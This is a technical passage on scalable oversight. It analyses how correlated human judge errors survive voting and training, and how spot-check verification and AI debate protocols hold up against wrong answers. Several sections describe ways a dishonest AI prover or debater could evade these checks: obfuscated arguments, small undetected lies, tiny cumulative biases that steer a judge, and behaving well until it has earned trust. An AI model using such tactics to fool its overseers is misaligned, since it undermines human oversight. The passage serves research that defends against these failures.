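Seeing the same AI output can also lead human judges to make the same errors. The confirmation bias experiments by Recchia and colleagues show how strong this influence can be.

In the preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban grammar. They gave a first answer, discussed the question with GPT-3.5 (an older OpenAI model) and gave a final answer. When asked directly beforehand, the model had been right on exactly three of each person's four questions. People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model's direct answers.

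People typically more than doubled the odds they gave the model's answer even when it was wrong, and more than quadrupled them when it was right. The half of participants who had first read the model's arguments for both options shifted less towards its answer and did better on the questions it got wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher.

The main experiment gave people more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions from similar fields. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question and were told that its answers were usually but not always correct. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48. The freelancers then researched each question online for about 20 minutes, and half of them also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up. Final accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without, not a significant difference.

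For the twelve questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of the suggestions would help a non-expert find the right answer. Several participants said they concluded that the AI was right because they had found nothing to contradict it, which is how research could raise their confidence in wrong answers.

If everyone had deferred to GPT-4, they would all have missed the same twelve questions, and a majority vote would have scored 75% however many people took part. There are signs that people's errors did overlap. In the researchers' statistical model, the differences between questions were about three times as large as the differences between people. Scores in the group without suggestions also had a standard deviation of only 4 percentage points. If every answer had an independent 26% chance of being wrong, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points, so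 people were probably missing many of the same questions. In the group with suggestions, the standard deviation was 6 points, about what luck would produce, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Another ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but with a standard deviation of 12 points, and two of them beat all 106 participants in the main experiment. Ten people are too few to show that working without AI makes errors more independent. This is worth testing, though, because a panel whose members are each right 73% of the time can do much better than that if they make different mistakes.

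UK AISI lists as an open question whether developers could improve training by pooling several raters' judgments and giving more weight to the confident raters. People's misplaced confidence in these experiments is a reason for caution, but their confidence was still somewhat informative, because it rose less when the AI was wrong than when it was right.

### Combining many decisions

Errors accumulate when a procedure builds one large decision from many small ones. If a decision has ten parts, each with a 1% chance of being bad, and one bad part ruins the whole, the decision fails almost 10% of the time. A larger decision built the same way from ten such decisions fails about 63% of the time.

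In 2016, Paul Christiano proposed a remedy called reliability amplification. It replaces a single agent, which can be a person or an AI system, with three:

1. Draw three agents independently and let them discuss the decision.
2. Have each agent propose an action.
3. Have each agent approve as many of the three proposals as it likes, and choose at random among those with the most approvals.

Let ε be the probability that an agent is bad. The vote fails if at least two of the three agents are bad, which has probability about 3ε², or 0.03% when ε is 1%. Exactly one is bad with probability about 3ε, or 3%. If the procedure picked a proposal at random in that case, it would choose the bad one a third of the time, and the failure rate would return to about ε.

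The failure rate falls only if the two good agents recognise each other's proposals as good. If they always do, it falls from ε to the order of ε². If they do so only half the time and the choice is otherwise random, a failure rate of 1% falls to about 0.5%.

If ε starts out small, reducing the error rate to the order of ε² would be enough to stop errors from accumulating. Combining ten parts turns an error rate of ε into about 10ε, and an ideal three-agent vote turns that into about 3(10ε)² = 300ε², which is less than ε only if ε is below 1/300. One round of combining and voting therefore lowers an error rate of 0.1% to 0.03%, and further rounds lower it more, but one round raises an error rate of 1% to about 2.6%.

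Engineers use a similar trick when they run a calculation three times and take the majority result. Christiano pointed out three ways in which agents making decisions are harder to combine:

- **No unique answer.** Correct calculations all give the same result, but good decisions can differ. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks one at random. If the agents can't recognise a good answer other than their own, no vote can push the failure rate below 1%. Long plans make this worse. If the agents choose the first step of one agent's plan, and that agent later turns out to be bad, the others may not know how to continue.
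- **Unequal abilities.** A bad agent that is much more capable than the other two could steer them towards a proposal whose flaws they can't see. At least one of the three agents is bad about 3ε of the time, so the vote could even be riskier than relying on one agent.
- **Less time to think.** The agents spend part of their time arguing and evaluating proposals, which leaves less for the decision itself.

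The calculation also assumes that a good agent acts well on every question, so failures depend only on which agents happen to be drawn. But three judges with the same blind spot would all fail on the same question. Christiano treated such questions as a separate problem and proposed meta-execution, which shows each judge only a small piece of the question.

### Random and adversarial labels

Developers usually collect one or a few labels per training question instead of asking a panel to answer every question. They then train a model, the student, on all the labels. This can work like a vote even if each question has only one label, because the student combines the labels of similar questions.

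Dana Angluin and Philip Laird showed in 1988 that if chance flips each label independently with probability η, a student given enough labels can still learn the right rule for any η below 1/2. The student chooses the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. With η = 30%, the right rule disagrees with about 30% of the labels. A rule that is wrong on 5% of questions disagrees with about 32%, and a large enough sample makes the difference clear. The number of labels their method needs grows like 1/(1 − 2η)². Raising η from 20% to 40% multiplies that number by nine, and raising it from 40% to 49% multiplies it by another hundred.

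When the judge's errors are systematic, choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels favours the wrong rule. If the judge always gets the same 5% of questions wrong, the right rule disagrees with 5% of the labels, while a rule that copies the judge disagrees with none. More labels only help the student copy the judge more exactly.

Michael Kearns and Ming Li studied the worst case, in which an adversary controls a share of the training examples and can choose both the questions and the labels. The student's error rate can stay below ε only if the adversary's share is less than ε/(1 + ε). This holds for nearly any family of rules the student might be learning. For a target error rate of 1%, the adversary's share must be less than about 0.99%.

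Suppose the flawed inference about moved beehives makes up 1% of all questions, and the adversary controls 99 out of 10,000 training examples. The other 9,901 examples include about 99 cases of this inference, correctly labelled "unsound". The adversary fills its 99 examples with the same inference, labelled "sound". Both labels now appear equally often, so the training data don't show which is right. If the student learns the wrong one, it is wrong on 1% of all questions.

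A student can therefore tolerate random errors in nearly half of its labels, but it can tolerate adversarial errors only up to about its target error rate. Human judges aren't adversaries, so the Kearns and Li limit may be too pessimistic for them. But when most judges accept the beehive inference, the wrong label is more common than the right one, which is worse for the student than the tie in the example.

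One exception relies on the same structure as self-correction. If the student can learn only rules from a known family, such as linear functions, and these rules differ enough from each other, the right one will still fit the labels best.

### Errors in preference data

Some training methods correct explicitly for random flips. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, a and b, without a separate reward model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version called Robust DPO, which uses this loss when a rater has preferred a:

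[(1 − η) · L(a over b) − η · L(b over a)] / (1 − 2η)

L(a over b) is the ordinary training loss for that label, and L(b over a) is the loss for the opposite label. On average, the subtraction exactly cancels the effect of random flips. The formula divides by zero at η = 1/2, which matches Angluin and Laird's limit.

The guide puts the real flip rate at 5% to 20% in most data, but *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flags 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human preferences, as probably wrong. Even 39% would be manageable if the errors were random. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with half of its labels replaced at random still reached 75.7% accuracy on one benchmark. Accuracy was 72.2% with three quarters replaced and 53.2% with all of them replaced, which is about what guessing would give.

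In the same experiments, a uniform shift in the ratings did almost no harm. Such a shift is a systematic error, but if every rating is one point too high, the better answer still has the higher rating. A systematic error does damage when it affects some answers more than others.

Real human errors often depend on what people are judging. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) collected new human labels for standard image datasets and found more complex patterns of mistakes than in the artificial noise researchers usually test. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore lets the probability of a flipped preference label depend on the pair of answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters who work under the same conditions can all lean the same way on certain prompts. A reward model would probably learn this bias, and collecting more data from the same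 raters wouldn't reliably prevent it.

Some learned biases are already known. According to *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, reward models often give too much weight to an answer's length or its agreement with the user, and too little to its factual accuracy. A major reason is that annotators can't always check the facts. When the researchers adjusted the training for each annotator's expected reliability, the resulting models gave more weight to factual accuracy. The method requires some idea of where annotators are unreliable, so it can't help with errors that nobody suspects.

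### Students that outperform their supervisors

Training sometimes produces a student that is better than its supervisor. In 2023, OpenAI researchers used a small model to stand in for human judges and trained a much stronger model on its labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts that a GPT-4-level student with a GPT-2-level supervisor recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between them. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization and score it as 0 if the student is no better than its supervisor and as 1 if it matches a student trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60% and a student trained on correct labels would score 90%, a student that reaches 75% has recovered half the gap.

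The results depend heavily on the method. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods on chat preference data and recovered at most 0.23 of the gap. Nine AI agents working in parallel recovered 0.97 within five days. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, but another of their methods improved a production-scale model by only half a point, which is within the noise.

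The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see how much of the gap they had recovered. That score was computed from the right answers. People who supervise an AI system that knows more than they do wouldn't have such a score, so they might not be able to tell which method works.

Researchers have several explanations for why a student can beat its supervisor. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, find that this is more likely when the student approximates the supervisor's "posterior mean", roughly an average of the predictions the supervisor might have made. On this account, training works much like a vote. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, show that in simple neural networks with plenty of data, the student corrects wrong labels early in training. They also observe that the student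 can get worse again if training goes on too long.

The student may also have learned the right answers in its earlier training. One of the agents' methods, which recovered 0.93 of the gap, searched the student's internal activity for a feature that behaves like truth and gave more weight to labels that agreed with it. The correction then comes partly from what the student had already learned, so it can remove systematic errors that no vote among supervisors would remove. As with other such searches, though, the feature is not guaranteed to represent truth.

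### Which errors the student learns

In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) derive which of a supervisor's errors a student inherits when the student's predictions depend linearly on the labels. They split the supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent and a part that it can't. In the simplest case, the student learns all of the first part and none of the second. In two of their examples, the supervisor's average squared error is 5, but the student's is 6 when it can represent the largest error and 3 when it can't, with everything else the same.

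So a more accurate supervisor isn't always a better one. Li and Cai also show that developers can't find the best mix of supervisors from their disagreements alone, because supervisors don't disagree about an error they all share. They construct two cases that are indistinguishable without correct labels but have opposite best mixes. Developers can tell the cases apart with a limited number of correct labels, but not with more labels from the same supervisors. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows in a related model that a student trained on biased labels doesn't converge on the right answers.

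In the honeybee report, a judge who misreads 412 as 142 makes a mistake that the student can't predict, so it averages out. But the judges' acceptance of the beehive inference follows a simple pattern that a capable student could easily learn. Experiments with small supervisors may understate this problem. A small model often errs because it doesn't understand the question, while a student trained on human writing has probably seen common human mistakes many times and may reproduce them easily.

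Students can also make new errors. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, looked for cases in which the strong model was confidently wrong while its supervisor was close to undecided. They found such cases in the preference data they tested, more often when the strong model's confidence varied more. The student can't have simply copied these errors, because the supervisor's output didn't clearly favor the wrong answer.

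| Error | Majority of many judges | Student trained on many labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judges misread figures at random | Removed | Averages out |
| Each judge has a different superstition | Mostly removed | Mostly averages out if the labels come from many judges |
| Most judges accept the same recognisable flaw | Remains | Usually learned, unless the student's own knowledge or a restricted family of rules corrects it |
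| Most judges share an error that the student can't represent | Remains | Not learned |
| The student is confidently wrong where the judge is undecided | Does not arise | Added by training |

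## Oversight procedures whose result survives some wrong answers

Voting and training are meant to improve the judge's answers, but both can leave errors that most judges share. Another option is to accept the answers as they are and combine them so that a few wrong ones can't change the result. Researchers have developed ways to do this for a single AI system proving a claim to a weak verifier and for two AI systems debating each other.

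### Robust computations

Chen and colleagues model an oversight task as a computation that sends ℓ questions to an oracle and combines the answers into a yes or no. The computation is ε-robust if, on every input, changing at most a fraction ε of the ℓ answers leaves its output the same. ε measures how much error the computation can tolerate, not how often the judge errs. If a changed answer leads to different later questions, the correct answers to those questions don't count as changes.

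Suppose the honeybee report passes only if judges call all 400 steps sound. This rule isn't robust, because a single changed answer turns a pass into a fail. Now suppose a review of 99 field studies concludes that the insecticide is safe if at least 50 of them are sound and found no harm. If 66 studies qualify, it takes 17 changed answers to overturn the conclusion, so it survives up to 16 wrong answers. If exactly 50 qualify, one wrong answer can overturn it. The definition of robustness covers every input, so the majority rule is robust only if results this close never occur.

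### Committing to the answers, then checking a few

Suppose a robust computation asks a million questions, far more than people could answer. An AI system, the prover, says that the output is yes. In Chen and colleagues' protocol, the verifier checks this in three steps:

1. The prover runs the whole computation, lists every question with the judge's answer, and sends a commitment, which is a short code computed from the list. The prover can later reveal any entry and show that it was on the list, but it can't change an entry without being caught.
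2. The prover shows that it knows a list that matches the code and makes the computation output yes. It does this with a cryptographic method that Joe Kilian published in 1992, which requires little communication and no questions to the judge.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, asks the prover to reveal them, and puts those questions to the judge. It accepts only if all the answers match.

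If more than a share ε of the listed answers are false, the chance that every check misses them is at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is below 1/e², or about 14%. If the share is ε or less, the false answers can't have changed the output, because the computation is robust. The prover has to commit to its answers before the verifier picks which ones to check, because otherwise it could correct just those.

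The number of checks depends on ε but not on the length of the computation. For ε = 1%, checking 200 questions is enough whether the computation involves ten thousand or a billion, and checking about 700 cuts the chance of missing the lies to below one in a thousand. The method saves little checking on a 400-step report.

The cryptography works only against provers with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also give a protocol that works against any prover, but it needs more questions and more computing by the verifier. Both versions require the verifier to have a description of the computation, so someone must already have written down how to do the task. Chen and colleagues leave open what to do about tasks that nobody knows how to specify.

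### Computations that need every answer

No protocol with a single prover can do this for every computation, a result whose proof Chen and colleagues credit to Barbara, Chiesa and Guan. Suppose a computation uses the unpredictable answers to a million questions and outputs whether the number of yes answers is even. Changing any one answer changes the output. If the prover changes just one, 200 random checks will find it only 0.02% of the time, so the verifier would have to check nearly every answer.

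Robustness is unnecessary if the oracle has enough structure. Suppose its answers are given by a low-degree polynomial over a large finite field, and it can answer at any field point. The prover encodes its list of questions as a polynomial G and its list of answers as a polynomial F, and commits to both. If the answers are right, F(u) equals the oracle's answer to G(u) at every field point u. The verifier picks one u at random and asks the oracle the single question G(u).

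Even one false answer makes F differ from the right polynomial, and two different polynomials agree at few points. For a million questions, an oracle of degree 100 and a field with 2¹²⁸ elements, the chance of missing a false answer is below one in 10³⁰.

People can't answer questions at field points, so a human judge can't be this oracle. The protocol also doesn't protect against the oracle's mistakes. It shows only that the prover reported the oracle's answers faithfully, so if the computation isn't robust, one wrong answer can still make the result wrong.

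### Human errors and lies share one budget

The spot-check protocol treats the judge's answers as correct by definition. If judges can be wrong, every wrong answer in the prover's list matters, whether it comes from a lie by the prover or a mistake by the judge. Suppose the computation gives the right output as long as at most a share ε of its answers are wrong, and the judge is wrong on a share β of the questions the computation asks. The output is guaranteed to be right only if undetected lies make up at most ε − β of the list.

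The verifier therefore needs 2/(ε − β) checks instead of 2/ε. With ε = 1%, that is 200 checks for a perfect judge, 400 if the judge is wrong on 0.5% of the questions, and 2,000 if the judge is wrong on 0.9%. At 1%, β equals ε and no number of checks is enough. β is the share of this computation's questions that the judge gets wrong, and it may be much higher than the judge's error rate under μ. If later questions depend on earlier answers, a prover could also use a few undetected lies to steer the computation towards questions that judges get wrong.

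The checks also reward the prover for predicting the judge's answers. If the judge is wrong on 0.5% of the questions, a prover that lists the right answer every time will pass 400 checks only about 13% of the time. To pass reliably, it has to learn what the judge believes rather than what is true, and copy the judge's mistakes. The output is still right, because the procedure tolerates that many mistakes.

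Random errors cause a different problem because nobody can predict them. If the judge gets 1% of answers wrong at random, a verifier that makes 200 checks will reject an honest prover about 87% of the time. To avoid this, the verifier would have to ask several people each question and take the majority answer.

### Stability in prover-estimator debate

In debate, a dishonest AI system can avoid being caught by making an argument that depends on every detail. Suppose one system, Alice, breaks a claim into sub-claims, and another, Bob, picks one that he thinks is false. They repeat this until the dispute is small enough for a judge to decide. In 2020 Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which Alice's argument contains a flaw that neither debater can find. For example, Alice can claim that a large number is prime and divide this into sub-claims, each saying that a different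 range of smaller numbers contains no factor. Bob can use a quick test to learn that the number isn't prime, but finding a factor may be infeasible, so he doesn't know which range to challenge.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives Bob the easier task of only assigning probabilities to the sub-claims. Alice then picks one of them and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. In the last round, the judge's verdict shows how far off Bob was. If there is one hidden flaw among ten sub-claims, Bob can give each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she gains very little.

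Bob could use the same tactic against a correct argument. Suppose all ten sub-claims are true and the conclusion needs every one. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He therefore gives each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true, which is off by only ten percentage points, but his answers together imply that the conclusion is certainly false.

An honest Alice can therefore be sure of winning only if her argument is stable. A step is ρ-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, however the errors are correlated. ρ is 10 for the argument with ten necessary parts and about 4 for the review in which 66 of 99 studies qualify. The 2025 preprint defined stability with conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later became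 co-authors found the error, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

Without stability, an honest Alice may lose, but a dishonest one still can't expect to win, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety. In Chen and colleagues' protocol, the computation must be robust for safety rather than usefulness. If it isn't robust, an honest prover still passes, but a dishonest one may also pass by telling a lie too small to find.

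The guarantee holds on average over questions, not for each one. The computation Bob needs grows like 2³ᑫ for q sub-claims, which is a factor of about a billion for ten sub-claims and infeasible for 99. The proof constructs a suitable Bob using an algorithm that needs the right answers. Nobody can run that algorithm, so developers would have to hope that training produces such a Bob.

### Checking one sub-claim at random

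*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. If her conclusion depends too heavily on a few of them, Bob points this out and she loses. Otherwise Bob, who doesn't need to know which sub-claims are false, picks one at random and the debate continues on it.

To decide how likely he should be to pick each sub-claim, Bob gives it a weight tᵢ of at least 0. Call a set of sub-claims sensitive if reversing all of Alice's answers in it would flip her conclusion. The weights in every sensitive set must add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest total weight that makes this possible:

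ρ = min Σ tᵢ

Bob picks sub-claim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false answers form a sensitive set, because correcting them would flip the conclusion. Their weights therefore add up to at least 1, and Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. This is the same ρ as in the definition of stability.

Suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 studies qualify. If her conclusion is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, which makes ρ equal to 66/17, or about 4. One random check then finds a false claim with probability at least 17/66, or about 1/4. If Alice says that only 50 studies qualify, one false claim can flip the conclusion. Then ρ is 50, and she loses at once if the debate allows at most 4.

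The computation that Chen and colleagues call ε-robust has a ρ of at most 1/ε, so the two conditions are related. Bob does better than a uniform spot check. A random pick from all 99 studies would find one of the 17 lies only 17% of the time.

If the debate has d levels, the probability that a lie reaches the last round and gets caught is at least 1/ρᵈ. The last column of the table gives ρᵈ for three levels with 99 sub-claims per step.

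| Alice's argument at each step | Fewest false answers that flip it | ρ | Chance that one check hits a lie | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 true, majority needed | 17 | about 4 | about 1/4 | 64 |
| 50 of 99 true, majority needed | 1 | 50 | 1/50 | 125,000 |
| All 99 true, all needed | 1 | 99 | 1/99 | 970,299 |

With ρ = 4, one run of the debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim, and 293 runs have at least a 99% chance. Each run requires one question to the judge, while checking every final sub-claim would require 99³, or 970,299. For an argument that needs all 99 parts at every step, ρ³ is also 970,299, so random checking saves nothing.

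The guarantee holds for every individual question, and Bob's strategy doesn't depend on Alice's. Li and colleagues also prove that the number of questions put to the judge can't be much lower if the debaters can't inspect how the judge decides and can only ask questions. If every step has ρ of at least 4, being right 99% of the time takes at least 63 questions to the judge for three levels, even if Alice's whole argument is visible from the start. This bound includes Bob's questions and assumes that the final sub-claims are all different.

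### When the judge gets the final sub-claim wrong

In Li and colleagues' protocol, Alice loses a run if her answer to the final sub-claim differs from the judge's. Over repeated runs, a single loss counts as proof that she lied. This is reasonable if the judge is always right, which the theorems assume.

Suppose instead that Alice is honest but the judge is wrong on 1% of the final sub-claims that Bob's picks lead to. Over 293 runs, she will lose at least one about 95% of the time, so the procedure will reject a true claim. Even if the judge is wrong on only 0.1%, this happens about a quarter of the time. The stability of her argument doesn't help, because the protocol doesn't take a majority vote across runs.

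Alice could avoid these losses by predicting the judge's mistakes and conceding those sub-claims. A stable argument can survive some concessions, but they raise ρ. If she asserts 65 studies instead of 66, ρ goes from 3.88 to 4.06, so she would lose immediately if the limit were exactly 4. The limit therefore needs some slack, which makes the debate require more resources.

A more forgiving rule would count losses. A lying Alice loses at least one run in 64, or about 16 in 1,000, if the judge recognizes her lies. If an honest Alice loses only five runs in 1,000 because of the judge's mistakes, the two cases are usually easy to tell apart.

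But this fails if the judge's mistakes coincide with Alice's lies, which would rarely happen if the mistakes were random. In the three-level example, each false claim needs only 17 false sub-claims one level down, which makes 17³ = 4,913 false ones among the 970,299 at the bottom. If the judge wrongly accepts all of these, Alice never loses a run, although the judge is wrong on only 0.5% of the final sub-claims. With five levels, 0.015% would be enough.

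The judge can also be wrong about the argument's structure. Li and colleagues require that people can easily verify that correct answers to the sub-claims settle the claim above them. But a judge might accept "if most studies found no harm, the insecticide is safe" without noticing that beekeepers had moved their weakest colonies. Every study could still have reported its results accurately, in which case Bob would find nothing wrong however many he checked.

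Prover-estimator debate averages rewards over many runs, so one wrong verdict doesn't decide the outcome, but the margin for error is small. With ρ = 4 and three levels of sub-claims, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average payoff of only 1/256, and one wrong verdict in the last round can lower her payoff for that run by up to 1. If the judge is wrong in more than one run in 256, the guaranteed payoff could disappear.

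Wrong verdicts may do even more damage during training. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study AI systems that must learn the right answers from the verdicts alone. For any constant m above 1, they construct problems on which the best deterministic learner makes m mistakes with a perfect judge. If the judge can be wrong in k rounds, every learner can be forced to make on the order of mk mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where a learner sees the label after each prediction, k wrong labels eventually add only about k mistakes.

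### Small shifts in every answer

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) considers a judge whose answers vary at random, and measures how much small errors in the answer probabilities can change the output of a computation. A computation is K-Lipschitz if shifting each of these probabilities by at most δ changes the probability of the output by at most Kδ. For a computation with T steps, K is at most on the order of T. For example, if a conclusion needs 1,000 answers of "sound", and the probability of each falls from 100% to 99.9%, the probability of the conclusion falls from 100% to 37%.

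This condition doesn't help much with the bad set. If judges give the right answer to some question 10% of the time instead of always, δ is 0.9, and the bound guarantees almost nothing even if judges are right on every other question. A robust computation can tolerate a few such questions, but its definition doesn't cover small shifts in judges' answer probabilities across all questions.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) examines how a debater could exploit a debate protocol's tolerance for small errors. Alice reports a probability for each step, and Bob can challenge one report. The verifier then samples the judge's answers and rules against Alice if her report was off by at least 1/(600K). Even for K = 1, the stated sample size is about 20 million answers, so the check isn't practical with human judges.

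Holland and colleagues prove that a bias below 1/(2400K) in every report hardly affects who wins the debate. In their example, Alice can use biases this small during a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe to hint that neglected maintenance caused the damage. Each hint is tiny, but they accumulate over many steps.

As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues also let Bob challenge Alice's average error over the last N reports. The threshold for this average is smaller by a factor of √N, so 100 reports can expose a steady bias about ten times smaller than a single report can. This requires more work from the verifier.

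### Making arguments robust with independent evidence

Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that most claims are either checkable by computer or stable enough for debate. Mathematical proofs depend on every step, but debaters could write them in a language that a computer can check, such as Lean. Scientific claims may be stable enough because they often rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. In the honeybee report, a computer could check the calculations and a debate could cover the field studies.

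Most real arguments probably have at least one weak point. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* agenda gives the example of an argument that first spells out what a question means and then presents evidence. If "safe" in the honeybee report means that no more colonies die within a year, all 99 studies may be about the wrong thing. The theorems for prover-estimator debate assume that everyone knows the right answer at such points, which UK AISI calls unrealistic. UK AISI asks whether some method can make unstable arguments stable, as error correction does for computation.

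Extra evidence helps only if Alice knows whether it is right. Irving points out in a comment that without this requirement, extending a problem to a polynomial over a finite field would always produce plenty of independent evidence. Alice would then have to defend the polynomial's values at points where she may be unable to work them out.

The pieces of evidence also mustn't all fail together. According to the 2026 forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, the original version of prover-estimator debate kept arguments stable by taking a majority vote over independent evidence. But studies that all rely on one false assumption produce a wrong majority, just as judges with a shared blind spot do, and checking each study separately wouldn't show that their errors were linked.

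Even weak correlation between errors can matter. The post uses a standard probability inequality to find the worst case for a given correlation. If each study is wrong 10% of the time and the correlation is 0.1, the majority could be wrong up to 5.3% of the time, however many studies there are. At a correlation of 0.01, the limit is about 0.6%.

The corrected definition of stability allows for correlated errors, and a shared flaw can make a lie easier to catch. If all 66 studies used the same faulty sensor and judges can recognise the fault, Bob will find it whichever study he picks. A shared flaw is dangerous when judges miss it, because then all 66 studies pass.

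Debaters can sometimes check independence by tracing where the evidence came from. Suppose 30 of the 66 favourable studies used the same hives, and we count them as one. The review then has 37 favourable studies out of 70, and two errors are enough to remove the majority. This raises ρ from about 4 to 18.5. A judge who wrongly accepted that the 30 studies were independent would have mistaken a delicate argument for a robust one, so the claim of independence can be a weak point too.

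Shared hives would appear in the studies' records, but a habit common to beekeepers everywhere might not. The forum post suggests estimating the correlation from past debates and refusing to rely on majority votes when the correlation is too high. This works only where someone later learns the right answers, and an AI system could behave well until it had built up a good record. UK AISI asks whether oversight methods could settle questions of independence themselves, but a debate about independence would depend on the same judges. Evidence of a different kind may be safer. For example, a laboratory test of the insecticide's toxicity wouldn't depend on where beekeepers put their weakest colonies.

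## A debate that allows for wrong judgments in unknown places

The protocols in the last section tolerate only a limited number of wrong answers in a single argument. The original assumption about judges instead allows errors in unknown places, on up to a share ε of all questions drawn from μ. Geoffrey Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (May 2025) sketches a debate that uses this assumption directly. The debate starts from a procedure that would reach the right conclusion if the judge made no systematic errors, and gives the debater who attacks the claim a limited power to overrule the judge.

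### The rules

Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it.

1. Bob picks a classifier R, which is a rule that marks some questions and leaves the rest alone.
2. The marked questions may make up at most a share ε of all questions: Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε, where x is drawn from μ.
3. Alice and Bob debate. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to the judge, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

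Suppose Alice's claim is false but the judge's errors favour her. Those errors lie in the bad set, whose share is at most ε, so Bob is allowed to mark that set and put in the right answers. Alice's argument then fails, because an argument for a false claim won't work with the right answers. Bob doesn't need to know which answers are wrong, because any permitted set of changes that defeats Alice is enough, and correcting the judge's errors is one such set.

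Irving first considers unbounded debaters, who can search through every possibility. Alice then wins if and only if she has an argument that survives every permitted set of changes, because Bob will find any set that breaks her argument and can't win without one.

Alice needs just as much if Bob has to pick his classifier first, even though she can then choose an argument that avoids his marks. If she has a suitable argument for every possible classifier, she can combine them into one long argument that holds if any one of its parts does, and this combined argument survives every set of changes.

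### A small example

Suppose there are only 1,000 questions, all equally likely, and ε is 1%. Bob may mark ten of them. In the review of 99 field studies, at least 50 must qualify, and the judge answers one question about each. If the judge says that 66 qualify, Bob would have to change 17 answers to bring the total below 50. He can change only ten, so Alice wins.

Suppose Alice instead relies on a single large trial. Bob marks the question about that trial, changes the answer to "unsound", and wins, even if the trial was faultless.

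The rule also protects against the judge's mistakes. If only 45 studies qualify but the judge wrongly accepts eight more, the count is 53. Bob can bring it down to 49 by changing any four "yes" answers, whether or not they are among the eight wrong ones.

This protection makes it harder for an honest Alice to win, because the judge's mistakes and Bob's changes can both count against her. If 66 studies qualify but the judge wrongly rejects ten of them, the count is 56, and Bob needs only seven changes to defeat a true claim. To be sure of winning, Alice would need 70 studies that really qualify, because the judge could wrongly reject ten and Bob could change ten more. In general, her argument has to hold even when a share 2ε of the questions are answered wrongly.

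### A share of all questions

Alice's majority holds in this example because the 99 studies make up almost a tenth of all the questions. If there were a million equally likely questions, Bob would be allowed to mark 10,000, so he could change the answers about all 99 studies and have 9,901 marks left.

Chen and colleagues count wrong answers as a share of the questions in one computation. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, do the same, but they require only that the conclusion stay the same despite the wrong answers for the input at hand, not for every possible input. Measured this way, the review with 66 favourable studies tolerates 16 wrong answers out of 99, or about 16%, whereas 16 out of a million questions would be only 0.0016%.

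This difference affects which kinds of redundancy help. Suppose Alice replaces one question with a majority vote over twenty rewordings. Bob must then change about half of the answers on that point, which is a large share of the questions in the argument but uses only about ten of his 10,000 marks. If Alice instead puts the same question to twenty people, Bob needs only one mark, because he marks questions and not individual answers.

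If all questions are equally likely, Bob can overrule every answer in any argument that uses 10,000 questions or fewer. If two thirds of the studies in an argument are favourable, he can remove the majority by changing a sixth of the answers, so the argument would need more than 60,000 studies to keep that majority.

The judge might not have to answer all 60,000 questions. In one protocol from *Debate is efficient with your time*, Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob points to a step he says is wrong, and the verifier checks only that step. With unbounded debaters, the verifier needs to read only about 20 bits when the input has a million bits. The paper leaves open how questions to a human judge would change this figure, but an argument can still be far larger than the part the judge checks. The harder problem is finding a claim to which so many questions are relevant.

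### The halting-oracle objection

Wei Dai raised this problem in a comment on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. In this example, a halting oracle replaces the human judge. The oracle determines whether any given computer program eventually stops, which no ordinary program can do in every case. Alice claims that a program T stops, but she can't prove it without the oracle. The distribution μ is uniform over programs.

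Alice could ask the oracle about T, or about programs that run T first and then do something else. Bob can mark all of these. If T is 100 bits long, only about one in 10³⁰ longer bit strings begins with T. Bob can therefore overrule every answer relevant to the claim and still be far below a limit of 1%. Alice then loses even if the oracle answered every question correctly.

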